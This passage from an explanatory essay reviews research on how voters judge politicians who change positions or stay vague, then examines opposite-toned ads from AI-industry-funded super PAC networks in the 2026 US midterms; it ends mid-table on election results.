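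Two of these explanations, which Nasr and Hoes call strategic, were that the party wanted to join a new governing coalition or that it had a new leader who wanted to reform it. The other two, which they call principled, were that the party was following new scientific evidence or responding to a large-scale crisis. Two further groups read that the party had refused to change despite the evidence or the crisis. Everyone then rated how likely they would be to vote for the party, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely).

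Nasr and Hoes expected voters to punish the strategic reversals and tolerate the principled ones. Instead, respondents were generally about half a point less likely to vote for a party that had reversed its position, whatever the reason. The one clear exception was a reversal on nuclear power in response to a crisis, after which the party was about as popular as in the control group. Germany was in an energy crisis because of the war in Ukraine, so respondents could see without an expert's help that circumstances had changed. The pandemic was nearly three years old by then, and a party that had only just changed its position because of it may have looked slow to react.

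On vaccination, respondents preferred a party that ignored the new evidence or the crisis to one that acted on it, by about a quarter of a point. On nuclear power, they preferred a party that responded to the crisis to one that ignored it, but they did not clearly prefer one that followed the new evidence.

Supplementary results qualify this. For all four reasons, respondents rated the party higher than the control group did when its new position matched their own, and lower when it did not. The comparison probably makes the party look better than it should, because about half of the control group had read about a party they disagreed with, so the higher ratings may not support Croco's view that people forgive a change they like. With the invented ratings for Mark Jones, a control group in which half rated a consistent ally (65) and half a consistent opponent (40) would average 52.5. A convert,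 at 55, would score above that average but 10 points below the ally.

Reversals hurt the party among people with little trust in politics, but the penalty shrank as trust rose and disappeared among the most trusting. On nuclear power, the most trusting people even preferred a party that had reversed its position to get into government. The link with trust is only a correlation, but the most trusting people forgave reversals made for bad reasons as readily as those made for good ones, which suggests they gave the party the benefit of the doubt instead of weighing its reasons.

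### A politician who cites new information

Robison (2016), in *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning*, reached a more hopeful conclusion from two American experiments. In June 2014, 1,550 adults read about a candidate's position on the Dream Act, an immigration bill for people who came to the United States as children. The candidate had either kept the same position for two years or switched. Depending on the version, the candidate who switched gave no reason, said the new position was fairer, or weighed the cost to government services against the benefit of more children of immigrants going to college.

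In June 2015, 1,078 people read a longer profile of a member of the House of Representatives. The baseline version mentioned no change of position. In the other versions, critics had accused the representative of flip-flopping on a patent bill, and the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had either rejected or confirmed the accusation. In some versions where the representative had switched, the profile also included an explanation. The representative said either that not switching would have betrayed a core belief in fairness, or that new details about the bill had emerged and it was important not to ignore new information.

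Robison combined respondents' general feelings about the politician with ratings of traits such as intelligence and leadership. The differences in the table are in standard deviations.

| Experiment and comparison | What respondents read | Difference in rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immigration, compared with a consistent candidate | Switched, no explanation | −0.30 |
| | Switched, cited fairness | −0.15 (could be chance) |
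| | Switched, weighed costs and benefits | −0.26 |
| Patents, compared with no mention of the issue | Accused of switching, but cleared | −0.28 |
| | Switched, no explanation | −0.40 |
| | Switched, cited a core belief | −0.15 (could be chance) |
| | Switched, cited new information | −0.04 (could be chance) |

Citing new information removed essentially the whole penalty for changing position on patents, and citing a core belief removed more than half of it. The results for immigration are much weaker. Citing fairness appears to halve the penalty, but chance could easily produce a difference of 0.15 in an experiment of that size. Citing costs and benefits barely helped.

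In the patent experiment, surprisingly, a representative who switched and cited new information was rated more highly than one who had kept their word but was falsely accused of breaking it. Perhaps this is because the falsely accused representative never got to speak, while the one who switched made a sensible remark about keeping an open mind. Open-mindedness was also one of the four things respondents rated, so the measure may have favoured that explanation.

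### How an explanation might work

Robison expected explanations to help in two ways. A good reason might persuade listeners that the new position is better, so fewer would disagree with the politician. It might also convince them that the politician had good motives, such as wanting good policy rather than votes. People tend to accept decisions they dislike when they trust the motives behind them.

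He found only a little evidence of persuasion. Respondents who read about a candidate who switched from opposing the Dream Act to supporting it, citing fairness, were about half a point more favourable to the bill on a seven-point scale than those who read about a consistent candidate. Most of this difference came from liberals, who were inclined to support the bill anyway, and conservatives' views did not change. A candidate who switched from support to opposition, also citing fairness, did not persuade respondents. Persuasion also doesn't explain the patent results well, because respondents never learned which side the representative was on.

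An explanation can improve a politician's ratings without improving people's view of the politician's motives. In the immigration experiment, explanations did not make people more likely to think the candidate wanted to help constituents or the country. If anything, they made people slightly more likely to suspect political motives, such as winning office. In the patent experiment, citing new information worked best, but people who read that explanation thought political motives mattered more than the representative's own views on policy. Robison suggests that explanations may work by calming anger or showing voters respect, but he did not test either idea.

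### Why the German and American results differ

Nasr and Hoes did not test a reversal without any explanation, so they could not measure how much an explanation helps. If the answers to their voting question had a standard deviation of about 1.8, which would be fairly typical for a seven-point scale, a penalty of half a point is about 0.28 standard deviations. That is close to the penalty for an unexplained switch in Robison's experiments, but German voters might have punished an unexplained reversal even more. Their experiment does show that a respectable reason generally worked no better than a self-serving one. Voters who hear no reason probably assume a self-serving one, so politicians with good reasons may gain little by stating them.

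The explanations also came from different people. Robison's politicians admitted in their own words that they had changed their minds, which gave listeners a chance to warm to them. In Germany, outside experts described the party's reasons. Robison also asked people what they thought of a politician, while Nasr and Hoes asked whether they would vote for a party.

The issue may matter most. Citing new information worked for a politician whose position respondents didn't know, on a patent bill few had heard of, and nobody had to accept a policy they disliked. On the Dream Act, where respondents knew both the old and new positions, Robison's explanations did much less, though he didn't test citing new information there. He cites an earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz in which people thought less of a president who backed out of a promise to enter a foreign conflict, unless he said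 he had new information. A president may well know things about a foreign conflict that the public doesn't, and a member of Congress may know more than voters about a patent bill. But Germans had been hearing about Covid vaccines for two years, so unspecified new evidence may not have impressed them.

Robison also tested the politicians' explanations without anyone contradicting them. *Can Elites Escape Blame by Explaining Themselves?* (2022) reports the later experiments in which explanations failed once someone else suggested an ulterior motive. A real politician who cites new information should expect a rival to say the change was a response to the polls.

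### Leaders who called their old position moral

Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, based their conclusion about leaders who abandon a moral stand on 15 studies with nearly 6,000 participants in total. In one study, described by Fradera (2018) in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*, nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some members gave a practical reason, such as the cost of changing government systems, and others called it "a matter of justice". Participants then learned that the member had changed position, again for either a practical or a moral reason.

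Politicians who had started with a moral reason seemed more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support after the change than those who had started with a practical one. All the politicians had changed position, so this difference measures the extra damage to those who had called the old position moral. Participants who agreed with the new position judged them only slightly less hypocritical than other participants did.

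This negative effect is modest, and some of the 15 studies did not find a significant effect on their own. The evidence for it is the pooled data and the range of situations studied, which included a manager choosing an environmentally friendly supplier and attack advertisements that accused a politician of flip-flopping.

A new moral argument did not make the change look courageous. One politician in the study still regarded the death penalty as a moral issue, but had realised that courts can never be completely certain of guilt. Kreps and colleagues found that when a leader had changed position after spending time with a prisoner on death row, people still thought the leader hypocritical but also more courageous. Senator Rob Portman also had a personal reason when he came to support same-sex marriage after his son came out as gay. According to Adams, circumstances outside the leader's control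 helped too, though less than personal experience.

Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that such studies leave out details we normally use to tell a genuine change of mind from pandering. This seems fair, since in real life we might know whether the politician lost donors over the change or had voiced doubts for years. Advance warning could be especially important, because surprise seems to be part of why people see hypocrisy. In a study described in Kellogg Insight's *surprising role of surprise in hypocrisy*, participants judged someone less harshly for going against a stated belief if that person came from an invented historical culture whose members often changed their moral beliefs.

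Moral language also has benefits. Kreps told Adams that leaders who use it look inspiring and persuasive at first. It hurts them only if they later change position. A speaker who uses a moral argument just to please one audience is therefore taking a risk, and Kreps gives much the same warning in Neuroscience News' *Mind Changing Can Be Risky*.

### Who accepts change in principle

People are more tolerant of changes of position in general than of a particular change. In *Who accepts party policy change?*, Meijers and Dassonneville (2026) asked more than 12,000 people in Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom whether parties should be able to change their policies, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Fewer than 5% chose "never". The median answer was 5 in Britain and the Netherlands and 4 in the other three countries.

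Populist attitudes were the strongest predictor of how accepting people were of changes of position. Meijers and Dassonneville measured these attitudes with six statements, including ones in favour of rule by ordinary citizens and against political compromise. People who scored one standard deviation higher were 0.24 standard deviations less accepting of change, and the pattern held in all five countries. It also held without the statement about compromise, which is almost a question about changing position. People more interested in politics were slightly more accepting. People on the far right were less accepting in every country except Britain, but people on the far left were not less accepting. These are correlations, and even populist attitudes account for only about 6% of the variation in people's answers.

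Respondents also said in their own words why they thought parties change position. Many in all five countries mentioned winning votes. Those who disliked change were especially likely to write about "power" and parties' "interests", while those who accepted it wrote about changing "circumstances" and new insights. So the people most open to change already assume that parties change for what Nasr and Hoes called principled reasons. The rest tend to assume selfish reasons, and may not believe a party that claims to have principled ones.

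Germans gave these fairly tolerant answers in spring 2022, about six months before other Germans punished the party in Nasr and Hoes's study for reversing its position. Both results can be right, since someone can think parties should be free to change their policies and still prefer to vote for one that hasn't. People answering the general question can also imagine a change they would like.

### Which positions look sincere

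In *A Question of Commitment*, Habersack (2025) surveyed 2,013 Austrians in March 2023 to test what makes a party's position look sincere. Respondents imagined that the party they felt closest to was losing votes to a new rival that took the opposite position on one issue. Their party either stood firm or adopted the rival's position. Half of the respondents were given the issue on which they held their most extreme view, which Habersack treated as a core issue, and the rest were given one on which they were close to neutral. The party's secretary-general justified the decision by referring either to the new rival or to discussions within the party.

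Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how much the party was acting from conviction rather than electoral strategy. The table averages results across the two justifications.

| Issue | Party stood firm | Party adopted the rival's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Peripheral | 5.2 | 4.0 |

Habersack concludes that parties look more committed when they act on core issues, whichever direction they move in, but his averages support this only for parties that stood firm. Parties that changed position looked less committed on core issues than on peripheral ones, and the fall in perceived commitment was about twice as large on core issues. A party's supporters probably won't see a reversal on an issue they care about as a sign of conviction.

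The justification made no significant difference. But neither version offered new evidence, and respondents had just read that the party was about to lose votes to a rival with the more popular position. *When Can Political Parties Credibly Change Their Policies?* found that people consider changing position under that kind of pressure opportunistic, so a sentence about internal discussions was unlikely to remove respondents' suspicion.

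Changing position also made respondents about 5% less willing to support their party. People with strong populist attitudes doubted the party's sincerity whether or not it changed position. They gave it little credit for keeping its position, although Meijers and Dassonneville found that such people are the most opposed to parties changing theirs.

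## Vague candidates against precise ones

A politician who has never stated an exact position has nothing to reverse, so vagueness is one way to avoid the penalty for changing sides. According to *Everything to Everyone* (Somer-Topcu, 2014), the economist Anthony Downs advised parties in a two-party system in 1957 to hide their positions "in a fog of ambiguity" to attract more voters, and parties with many competitors to make clear how they differ. In 1972, the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle worked out that the success of the two-party strategy depends on whether voters like taking risks.

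### What vagueness should cost

Suppose a voter's own position on some scale is v, and she dislikes a policy in proportion to the square of its distance from v. A policy two steps away is then four times as bad for her as one that is one step away. Economists call this quadratic loss. A precise candidate at p is worth −(v − p)² to her. A vague candidate could turn out to hold any of several positions, with an average of μ and a variance of σ², so she values him at

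−(v − μ)² − σ²

Vagueness lowers every voter's evaluation of a candidate by the same amount, which equals the variance of the positions he might take. He loses support because a bad surprise hurts a voter more than an equally large good surprise helps her.

Suppose a seven-point scale for government services runs from 1, a large increase, through 4, no change, to 7, a large decrease. A vague candidate says he will increase services but not by how much. If positions 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, his average position is 2 and the variance is 0.67. To a voter at 4, a precise candidate at 2 is worth −4, the negative of the squared distance between them. The vague candidate could be three, two or one steps away from her. The squares of these distances are 9, 4 and 1, which average 4.67, so he is worth −4.67.

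This penalty is so small that she should choose the vague candidate if the middle of that candidate's range is even one whole step closer to her than the precise candidate is. On this scale, vagueness should decide her vote only when the two are equally far away, and then she should always choose the precise one.

The result changes if the voter likes risk or is optimistic about what the vague candidate will do. The table shows how she could value the same two candidates.

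| How the voter at 4 judges candidates | Precise, at 2 | Vague, from 1 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By squared distance (dislikes risk) | −4 | −4.67 |
| By distance (indifferent to risk) | −2 | −2 |
| By the square root of distance (likes risk) | −1.41 | −1.38 |
| By squared distance, but optimistically | −4 | −3.33 |

In the third row, the chance that the vague candidate is at 3 matters more to the voter than the chance that he is at 1. Shepsle argued that a challenger could win over voters like her by taking a vague position centred on the incumbent's precise one. But even a voter who loves risk has no reason to prefer a vague candidate to a precise one who agrees with her completely.

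In the last row, she dislikes risk but thinks the vague candidate is three times as likely to be at 3 as at 1. She would rate the two candidates equally if she expected him to be just one-sixth of a step closer to her than the middle of his range.

Researchers usually assume that voters dislike risk, but the evidence from real elections is mixed. Tomz and Van Houweling cite two studies. Bartels found that voters in the 1980 presidential election disliked being unsure where the candidates stood, while Berinsky and Lewis concluded that most Americans neither punish nor reward such uncertainty. Neither study could show whether voters were unsure because the candidates had been vague or because the voters had not heard their positions.

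### A thousand Americans choose

In August 2007, Tomz and Van Houweling surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,001 American adults, using the same scale for government services. Respondents gave their own position, then chose between two candidates on this issue alone. One candidate took an exact position, while the other wanted to increase or decrease services without saying by how much. In a second pair, the vague candidate's range covered three positions around the middle of the scale. Half of the respondents knew the candidates only by letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

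The candidates' distance from the respondent mattered most. Without party labels, 4% chose the vague candidate when the precise one was at least four steps closer, and 94% did when the vague one was that much closer. With labels, the figures were 0% and 98%. The table shows contests with smaller gaps.

| Where the candidates stood | Chose the vague one, no party labels | Chose the vague one, party labels |
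| --- | --- | --- |
| Precise candidate one step closer | 22% | 24% |
| Tie: precise candidate at the centre of the vague range | 32% | 50% |
| Tie: voter halfway between the two | 64% | 62% |
| Vague candidate one step closer | 79% | 72% |
| Average of the two kinds of tie | 48% | 56% |

Tomz and Van Houweling conclude that vagueness does not significantly hurt candidates. But the 48% is a simple average over two kinds of tied choice. Without labels, the vague candidate won 32% of the first kind and 64% of the second, so vagueness hurt in one and helped in the other. Judging by the margins of error, the first kind was more than twice as common. If so, the vague candidate won only about 42% of all the tied choices without labels.

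The second kind of tie is more like a general election, where the parties stand on opposite sides and swing voters are between them. Most people chose the vague candidate in this kind of tie, which voters with quadratic loss would never do. In the first kind, the candidates differed only in how precise they were. Tomz and Van Houweling tried to word the description neutrally, but they suspect that some respondents took it as a criticism of the vague candidate. Party labels probably raised the vague candidate's share to 50% because they gave people another way to choose.

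Vagueness may therefore not hurt a candidate against an opponent from the other side, but it may hurt against a rival who offers a definite version of the same policy. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that vagueness could also be useful in primaries, because a candidate can announce a moderate position later without contradicting himself. This would avoid the character penalty that Mark Jones suffered. But primary rivals often want similar things and have the same party label, so the 32% may better indicate how a vague candidate would do there.

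Some respondents agreed exactly with the precise candidate, whose position was also at the centre of the vague candidate's range. Even so, 25% of these respondents chose the vague candidate when there were no labels, and 40% did when labels were shown. Neither optimism nor a taste for risk can explain this. Some probably clicked on the wrong candidate or didn't read carefully, but Tomz and Van Houweling had found an error rate of only 15.5% in earlier research. Others may have taken the broad position as a sign of flexibility.

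### The same people, with and without vagueness

Respondents later saw more pairs of supposedly new candidates. Some pairs repeated an earlier choice but replaced the vague candidate with a precise one at the middle of his range. This let Tomz and Van Houweling see whether vagueness had changed anyone's choice.

Without labels, 39 people chose the vague candidate but not his precise equivalent, and 35 did the opposite, giving the vague candidate a net gain of 4 votes out of 482, or 0.8 percentage points. With labels, he gained 9 out of 429, or 2.1 points. In close contests, the gain was 2.6 points without labels and 3.6 with them. The gains without labels could easily be due to chance.

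The comparison without labels also leaves out the ties in which vagueness did worst. When the precise candidate stood at the centre of the vague range, replacing the vague candidate with a precise one at that centre would have produced two identical candidates, so the researchers did not repeat those choices. The 0.8-point gain therefore probably makes vagueness look somewhat better than it was.

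With party labels, vagueness helped candidates mainly among their own party's supporters. Of 114 such supporters, 14 chose the other party when their own candidate was precise. When he was vague, he won over seven of those 14 and lost one of the other 100, a net gain of six votes, or 5.3 points. Among supporters of the other party, he gained four votes and lost four. These numbers are very small, but a separate question produced a similar pattern.

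That question asked respondents to guess where a vague candidate really stood. Democrats and Republicans placed their own party's candidate 0.32 steps closer to themselves than the middle of his range. They placed the other party's candidate only 0.11 steps further away, a difference that could be due to chance. They were not optimistic in this way about candidates without party labels. In the worked example, 0.32 steps is nearly twice the optimism needed to cancel the penalty for vagueness.

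Among people whose own position was halfway between two candidates without party labels, 64% chose the vague candidate. Optimism cannot explain this, but attitudes to risk explain some of it. Without labels, people who said they avoid risks were about 9 percentage points less likely than others to choose the vague candidate. The difference was about the same for people who felt extremely sure of their own position, but it was borderline statistically significant. With party labels, both differences shrank to about 5 points and could be due to chance.

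### How vague candidates usually are

The vague candidates' ranges covered three of the seven positions. To check whether this was realistic, Tomz and Van Houweling examined tax proposals from 44 debates in the 2008 presidential campaign. Of the 429 proposals about the level of a tax, 48% were precise. Another 41% covered three positions, usually because the candidate wanted a tax to go up or down but didn't say by how much, and 10% covered four. Only 1% left it unclear whether the tax would rise, fall or stay the same.

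So the experiment tested a common level of vagueness, but we can't assume that voters would tolerate a statement compatible with nearly any policy, such as a call for "sensible rules" or "guardrails" on AI. The popular promise to the middle class in Hersh and Schaffner's study was also very general, but most listeners could at least tell from it that the candidate was on their side.

Opponents can also draw attention to a candidate's vagueness, which nobody did in the experiment. Gary Hart benefited from being vague in the 1984 Democratic primary until Walter Mondale asked him in a televised debate, "Where's the beef?" A candidate can answer this kind of attack by presenting vagueness as a virtue. In 2007, Hillary Clinton declined to say whether she would raise the cap on payroll taxes, explaining that it would be a mistake to start negotiating before there was a bipartisan process.

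### Broad appeals in Europe

Somer-Topcu tested Downs's claim that parties with many competitors should be clear, using elections in nine Western European countries from the early 1980s to 2011. She studied a strategy she calls a broad appeal, which means convincing people with different views that the party would represent them. It can involve vagueness but doesn't have to. For example, before the 2001 election, the Danish Liberals promised more money for hospitals to attract centre-left voters and stricter immigration rules to attract right-wing ones. In 1998, the German Social Democrats campaigned with both a left-wing chairman, Oskar Lafontaine, and a moderate candidate for chancellor, Gerhard Schröder.

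Recording everything each party told each group would be very hard, so she measured how much voters disagreed about where each party stood on a left-right scale. Her measure is 0 if everyone places the party at the same point and 1 if their answers are spread evenly across the scale. She then compared changes in disagreement with 241 changes in the vote shares of 60 parties.

Parties gained votes when disagreement about them grew. A party with a fairly large rise in disagreement (0.06) did about 2.3 percentage points better than one with a fairly large fall (0.04). For comparison, the average party's vote share moved 3.3 points, up or down, between elections. A party that moved one point closer to the average voter on the left-right scale lost about 2.4 percentage points, other things being equal.

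Voters also seemed to think broad parties were closer to them. On an 11-point scale, a voter who is 2.5 points from where experts place a party would place it about 0.7 points closer to herself if disagreement about the party rose from 0.2 to 0.6. The pattern was nearly as strong among people who did not support the party, so it isn't just due to loyal voters assuming their party agrees with them.

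These results are weaker evidence about strategy than an experiment would be. Voters may disagree about where a party stands because it has a new leader or because they are confused, and a party may broaden its appeal when it already expects to gain votes. People who don't know a party's position may also guess somewhere near the middle, which would make an extreme party look closer to most voters even if it hadn't tried to attract them. Somer-Topcu found similar results among people with high and low interest in politics, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

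She also measured only the next election. Lafontaine resigned less than a year after the 1998 victory as Schröder's government moved towards the centre, and the party lost votes at every election until 2013. In *The broad-appeal strategy and policy representation*, Tromborg and Jensen (2024) point out that a government that appealed to everyone may have promised more than it can deliver. But it may also have promised each group only what it can deliver, because it expects those voters to punish it for broken promises.

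### When voters care about the issue

Most people don't have strong feelings about the exact level of government services. The conference paper *Too Important to Ignore* (2022) tested whether vagueness still works on issues they care about more, using a survey of 1,869 Dutch adults in March 2021. Respondents had a budget of 36 credits to spend on votes for or against six policies, such as admitting more refugees or banning factory farming. One vote on a policy cost 1 credit, two cost 4 and six cost all 36, so respondents could not cast many votes on every policy.

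Respondents then saw ten pairs of invented candidates from real Dutch parties and chose one from each pair. On each policy, a candidate agreed with the respondent, disagreed or was vague. When respondents had spent no votes on a policy, they liked vague candidates almost as much as candidates who agreed with them. When they had spent four or five votes on it, a vague candidate did clearly worse than one who agreed, though still better than one who disagreed.

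A candidate can't agree with everyone, so the useful comparison is between being vague to everybody and siding with the majority. Let A, D and V be the chances that a voter chooses a candidate who agrees, disagrees or is vague. If a share a of voters are in the majority, siding with them gives an average chance of a × A + (1 − a) × D. This is better than being vague when a is greater than

a* = (V − D) / (A − D)

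On the issues people cared about least, a candidate does better staying vague unless about 80% of people agree with their position. On the most important issues, this threshold was about 55%. The 80% figure is probably less reliable, because agreeing and disagreeing have similar effects when people don't care about an issue, so a small error in estimating either effect can move the threshold a lot.

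If people who care more about an issue only felt every distance more strongly, A, D and V would move further apart in the same proportion and the threshold would stay the same. Since it does fall, they must also be less optimistic about vague candidates or dislike vagueness more for its own sake. *Too Important to Ignore* found signs of both. People who cared about an issue placed the vague candidate further from themselves than one who agreed with them, but this accounted for only about a quarter of the penalty. The rest may be a judgement of the candidate's character, or a dislike of not knowing what he will do.

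The study did not randomly assign how much respondents cared, so people who spent five votes on refugees may differ from others in ways that also affect how they feel about vagueness. Still, the results suggest that a party may need to change its strategy even if no voters change their opinions. A vague position on refugees worked best among likely Social Democratic voters because they were divided. If those who wanted to admit more refugees came to care more about the issue, the party would do better to side clearly with them.

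*Too Important to Ignore* cites a 2018 study by Piston and colleagues in which American voters were much more accepting of vague candidates of their own race. This resembles the optimism that Democrats and Republicans showed about their own party. People seem to interpret vague statements more favorably when they already see the speaker as one of them. The paper also cites an experiment by Nasr that compared several ways of avoiding a clear position. Vagueness worked best and arguing for both sides also worked, but changing position and attacking others were likely to backfire.

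### Telling different voters different truths

So far, each vague candidate has made the same statement to everyone. Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, uses a mathematical model to show what happens when a candidate can make a different vague statement to each group. In her main example, voters have quadratic loss, so they dislike vagueness.

Voters choose between the status quo, at 0 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a challenger whose policy, x, only he knows. Before the campaign, they consider every value of x equally likely. The challenger can't lie, but he can be vague by saying only that x is within a range. Left-wing voters want a policy of −0.2 and right-wing voters want 0.4, and he needs the support of both groups to win.

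If he makes one public statement, he can't win. Compared with the status quo, a voter at v expects to gain

2v × (average of x) − (average of x²)

The second part is always a loss, so a left-wing voter, whose v is negative, can gain only if she expects x to be negative on average, and a right-wing voter can gain only if he expects x to be positive on average. Everyone who has seen the same statement expects the same average, so at most one of the two groups will vote for the challenger.

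With private advertisements, he can tell left-wing voters whether x is between −0.4 and 0.2, and right-wing voters whether it is between −0.4 and 0.8. If x is in the first range, left-wing voters expect an average of −0.1. Both parts of the formula then come to 0.04, so they are indifferent, and the model assumes they vote for him. Right-wing voters expect an average of 0.2, both parts come to 0.16, and they vote for him too. He wins whenever x is in both ranges, which is 30% of the time, instead of never.

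Each group of voters understands the candidate's strategy and breaks even on average. But whenever he wins, one group has almost always voted for a policy it likes less than the status quo. If x is −0.3, right-wing voters get a policy 0.7 away from what they want, while the status quo was only 0.4 away. Both advertisements were true and a single policy satisfies both, so the positions are compatible. An organization that never contradicts itself can still win support from people who would oppose it if they knew everything it had told others.

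A challenger can use the same tactic to win a majority election that seems hopeless. Suppose 40% of voters are on the left, 40% are on the right and 20% want exactly the status quo. The median voter likes the status quo best, so no public statement can beat it, but private advertisements can win over the 80% on the left and right. Polarisation makes this easier, because voters further from the status quo will accept a wider range of alternatives. If right-wing voters' preferred position moves from 0.4 to 0.5, the challenger's chance of winning rises from 30% to 34%.

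In this example, a leak hurts the challenger only when it reaches the side that received the vaguer message. A right-wing voter who sees the left-wing advertisement learns that x is at most 0.2 and probably negative, so he votes against the challenger. A left-wing voter who sees the right-wing advertisement learns nothing new, because her own advertisement gave a narrower range.

The advantage depends on several assumptions. Voters must be able to verify what the challenger tells them, since they would ignore claims he could make regardless of his policy. The advantage disappears if both candidates can target equally well, because they then reveal everything. In an earlier version of the paper, Titova (2024) points out that voters must also care about whom they support, not only about who wins. In a very small election, a left-wing voter who cared only about the result would realise that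 her vote matters only if the right-wing voters have also approved of the challenger, which should make her suspicious. In a large election, people have little reason to think this way.

Titova recommends making all political advertisements public, so that every voter has the same information. This would solve the problem in her model, but real voters may draw different conclusions from the same statement. In Tomz and Van Houweling's study, Democrats and Republicans each assumed that a vague candidate from their own party was closer to their views than the candidate's words implied. If a party's left-wing and right-wing supporters both make this assumption, one vague public statement can have much the same effect as a separate private message to each group.

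## AI-funded groups with opposite advertisements in the 2026 US midterms

Titova's challenger tells each group of voters a different truth about one policy. In the US congressional elections of 3 November 2026, two networks of groups funded by the AI industry also told Democrats and Republicans different things, but the networks often left out the policy they cared about.

An online advertisement in Utah called the Democratic congressional candidate Ben McAdams trustworthy because he had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. Another, in Texas, praised the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced both to the same source of money. Her analysis for Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, covered more than 300 online video campaigns.

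### Two networks and their money

The money for both advertisements came from Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. Leading the Future opposes rules that it thinks would constrain AI and wants a single national standard to override state laws. According to Koltai, it received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. It passes most of what it spends to other super PACs, mainly Think Big, which advertises to Democrats, and American Mission, which advertises to Republicans.

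The rival network belongs to Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants safety rules for AI and has received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic. It funds Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. In Texas, the two groups paid for advertisements supporting the Democrat Colin Allred and the Republican Carlos De La Cruz. Koltai found that this network's advertisements also seemed to support or criticise Trump depending on which voters they targeted.

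The table shows how much each network had given its two main super PACs, according to the federal filings that Koltai examined.

| Network | What it wants | To its Democratic super PAC | To its Republican super PAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national standard | $20 million | $20 million |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards | $19.4 million | $8.2 million |

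Leading the Future divided this money equally between the two parties, but groups on its side of the argument spent more on Republicans. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted $18.5 million for Republicans and $11 million for Democrats.

Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors, though Anthropic announced its support. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the nonprofit not to spend Anthropic's money on elections. Public First Action still gave its super PACs about $24 million, presumably from other donors or from gifts without that condition.

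### A different subject

None of the advertisements for McAdams, Gober, Allred and De La Cruz mentioned AI, and Koltai found that this was common. In June, ArcaMax carried a story about similar advertisements, including one that praised Val Hoyle, a Democratic representative from Oregon, for "standing up to big pharma" and fighting for local jobs.

Leading the Future never gave its own opinion of Trump's movement, though its advertisements make it seem to be against the movement in Utah and for it in Texas. This looks most like taking incompatible positions, out of the five ways of speaking differently. But the advertisements told voters where each candidate stood, which may have been accurate both times. The group's AI policy was the same in both states, and McAdams and Gober could both vote for that policy.

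The networks changed the subject rather than giving different reasons for one policy. Viewers heard no reasons for the policy and had no way of knowing that it was at stake. Even a vague call for "sensible rules" on AI would have told them more. The senators who wrote tailored letters about immigration did something similar when they brought up other positions that the reader would like, but they also admitted how they had voted.

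A Democrat in Utah who found out might therefore object that Think Big's funders were two-faced about Trump, or that people from the AI industry were trying to gain an ally in Congress without telling her. The second objection would be just as strong if the funders had only ever backed Democrats.

It's also unclear whether she would blame McAdams, who had not contradicted himself and could not control what an independent group said about him. In the experiments on changing position, people judged a politician or party that had itself been inconsistent, so the results are a poor guide to how much a candidate suffers when a sponsor is inconsistent.

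Leading the Future did argue about AI in its most expensive campaign, at least at first. It opposed Alex Bores in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. An early advertisement against him argued that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station.

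Think Big also accused Bores of "enabling ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency, because he used to work for the data company Palantir. *The Influence Machine* points out that Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, was one of the network's backers. Lonsdale therefore helped to fund a group that told Manhattan Democrats that working for Palantir should disqualify a candidate, which he presumably didn't believe. This is closer to a real contradiction than the advertisements about MAGA are.

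### The case for backing both parties

According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), Public First believes that both parties have to treat AI safety as their own issue. This is a reasonable defence of working with both, because a law that only one party supports may not last once that party loses power, and a group can't be sure who will control the next Congress. The same reasoning applies to Leading the Future, which needs Congress to pass its national standard.

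Members of both parties sometimes agree about AI. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove that part (Curi, 2026, *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*).

This defence explains why a network would pay for both McAdams and Gober, but not why it would leave AI out of the advertisements. Public First could have told both Democrats and Republicans that its candidates wanted safety rules. Its reason for not doing so was probably practical, since a super PAC that wants a friendly member of Congress doesn't need to change anyone's mind about AI, and a candidate's attitude to Trump may win more votes. Leading the Future had a further reason to avoid the subject, because AI was unpopular. Rouhandeh cites a CNN poll from September in which more than 75% of people had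 fears or concerns about AI's growth.

The networks also faced little risk from leaks. By Sledge's count, they spent $50.7 million on primaries, where most voters favour the same party. A Republican primary draws few of the people who would dislike an advertisement praising a "MAGA warrior", so the break-even leakage rate matters less there than in a general election.

Anyone could have compared the advertisements, because Google keeps a public archive of political videos and federal filings link the super PACs to their funders. Titova recommends making all political advertisements public, which had largely been done for these videos. But few voters search archives, so someone had to compare the advertisements and trace the funding for them. Koltai published her findings the day before the election.

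### Results by network

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage, using a different tracker, gives $72.3 million. The table covers the main candidates whose results Sataua and Gage report, plus Jay Feely and Jimmy Gomez, whom Leading the Future had backed according to *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026). It leaves out Leading the Future's wins in safe seats.

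| Network and party | Won | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future, Democrats | Jared Moskowitz | Jimmy Gomez |
| Leading the Future, Republicans | None | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout, Jay Feely |
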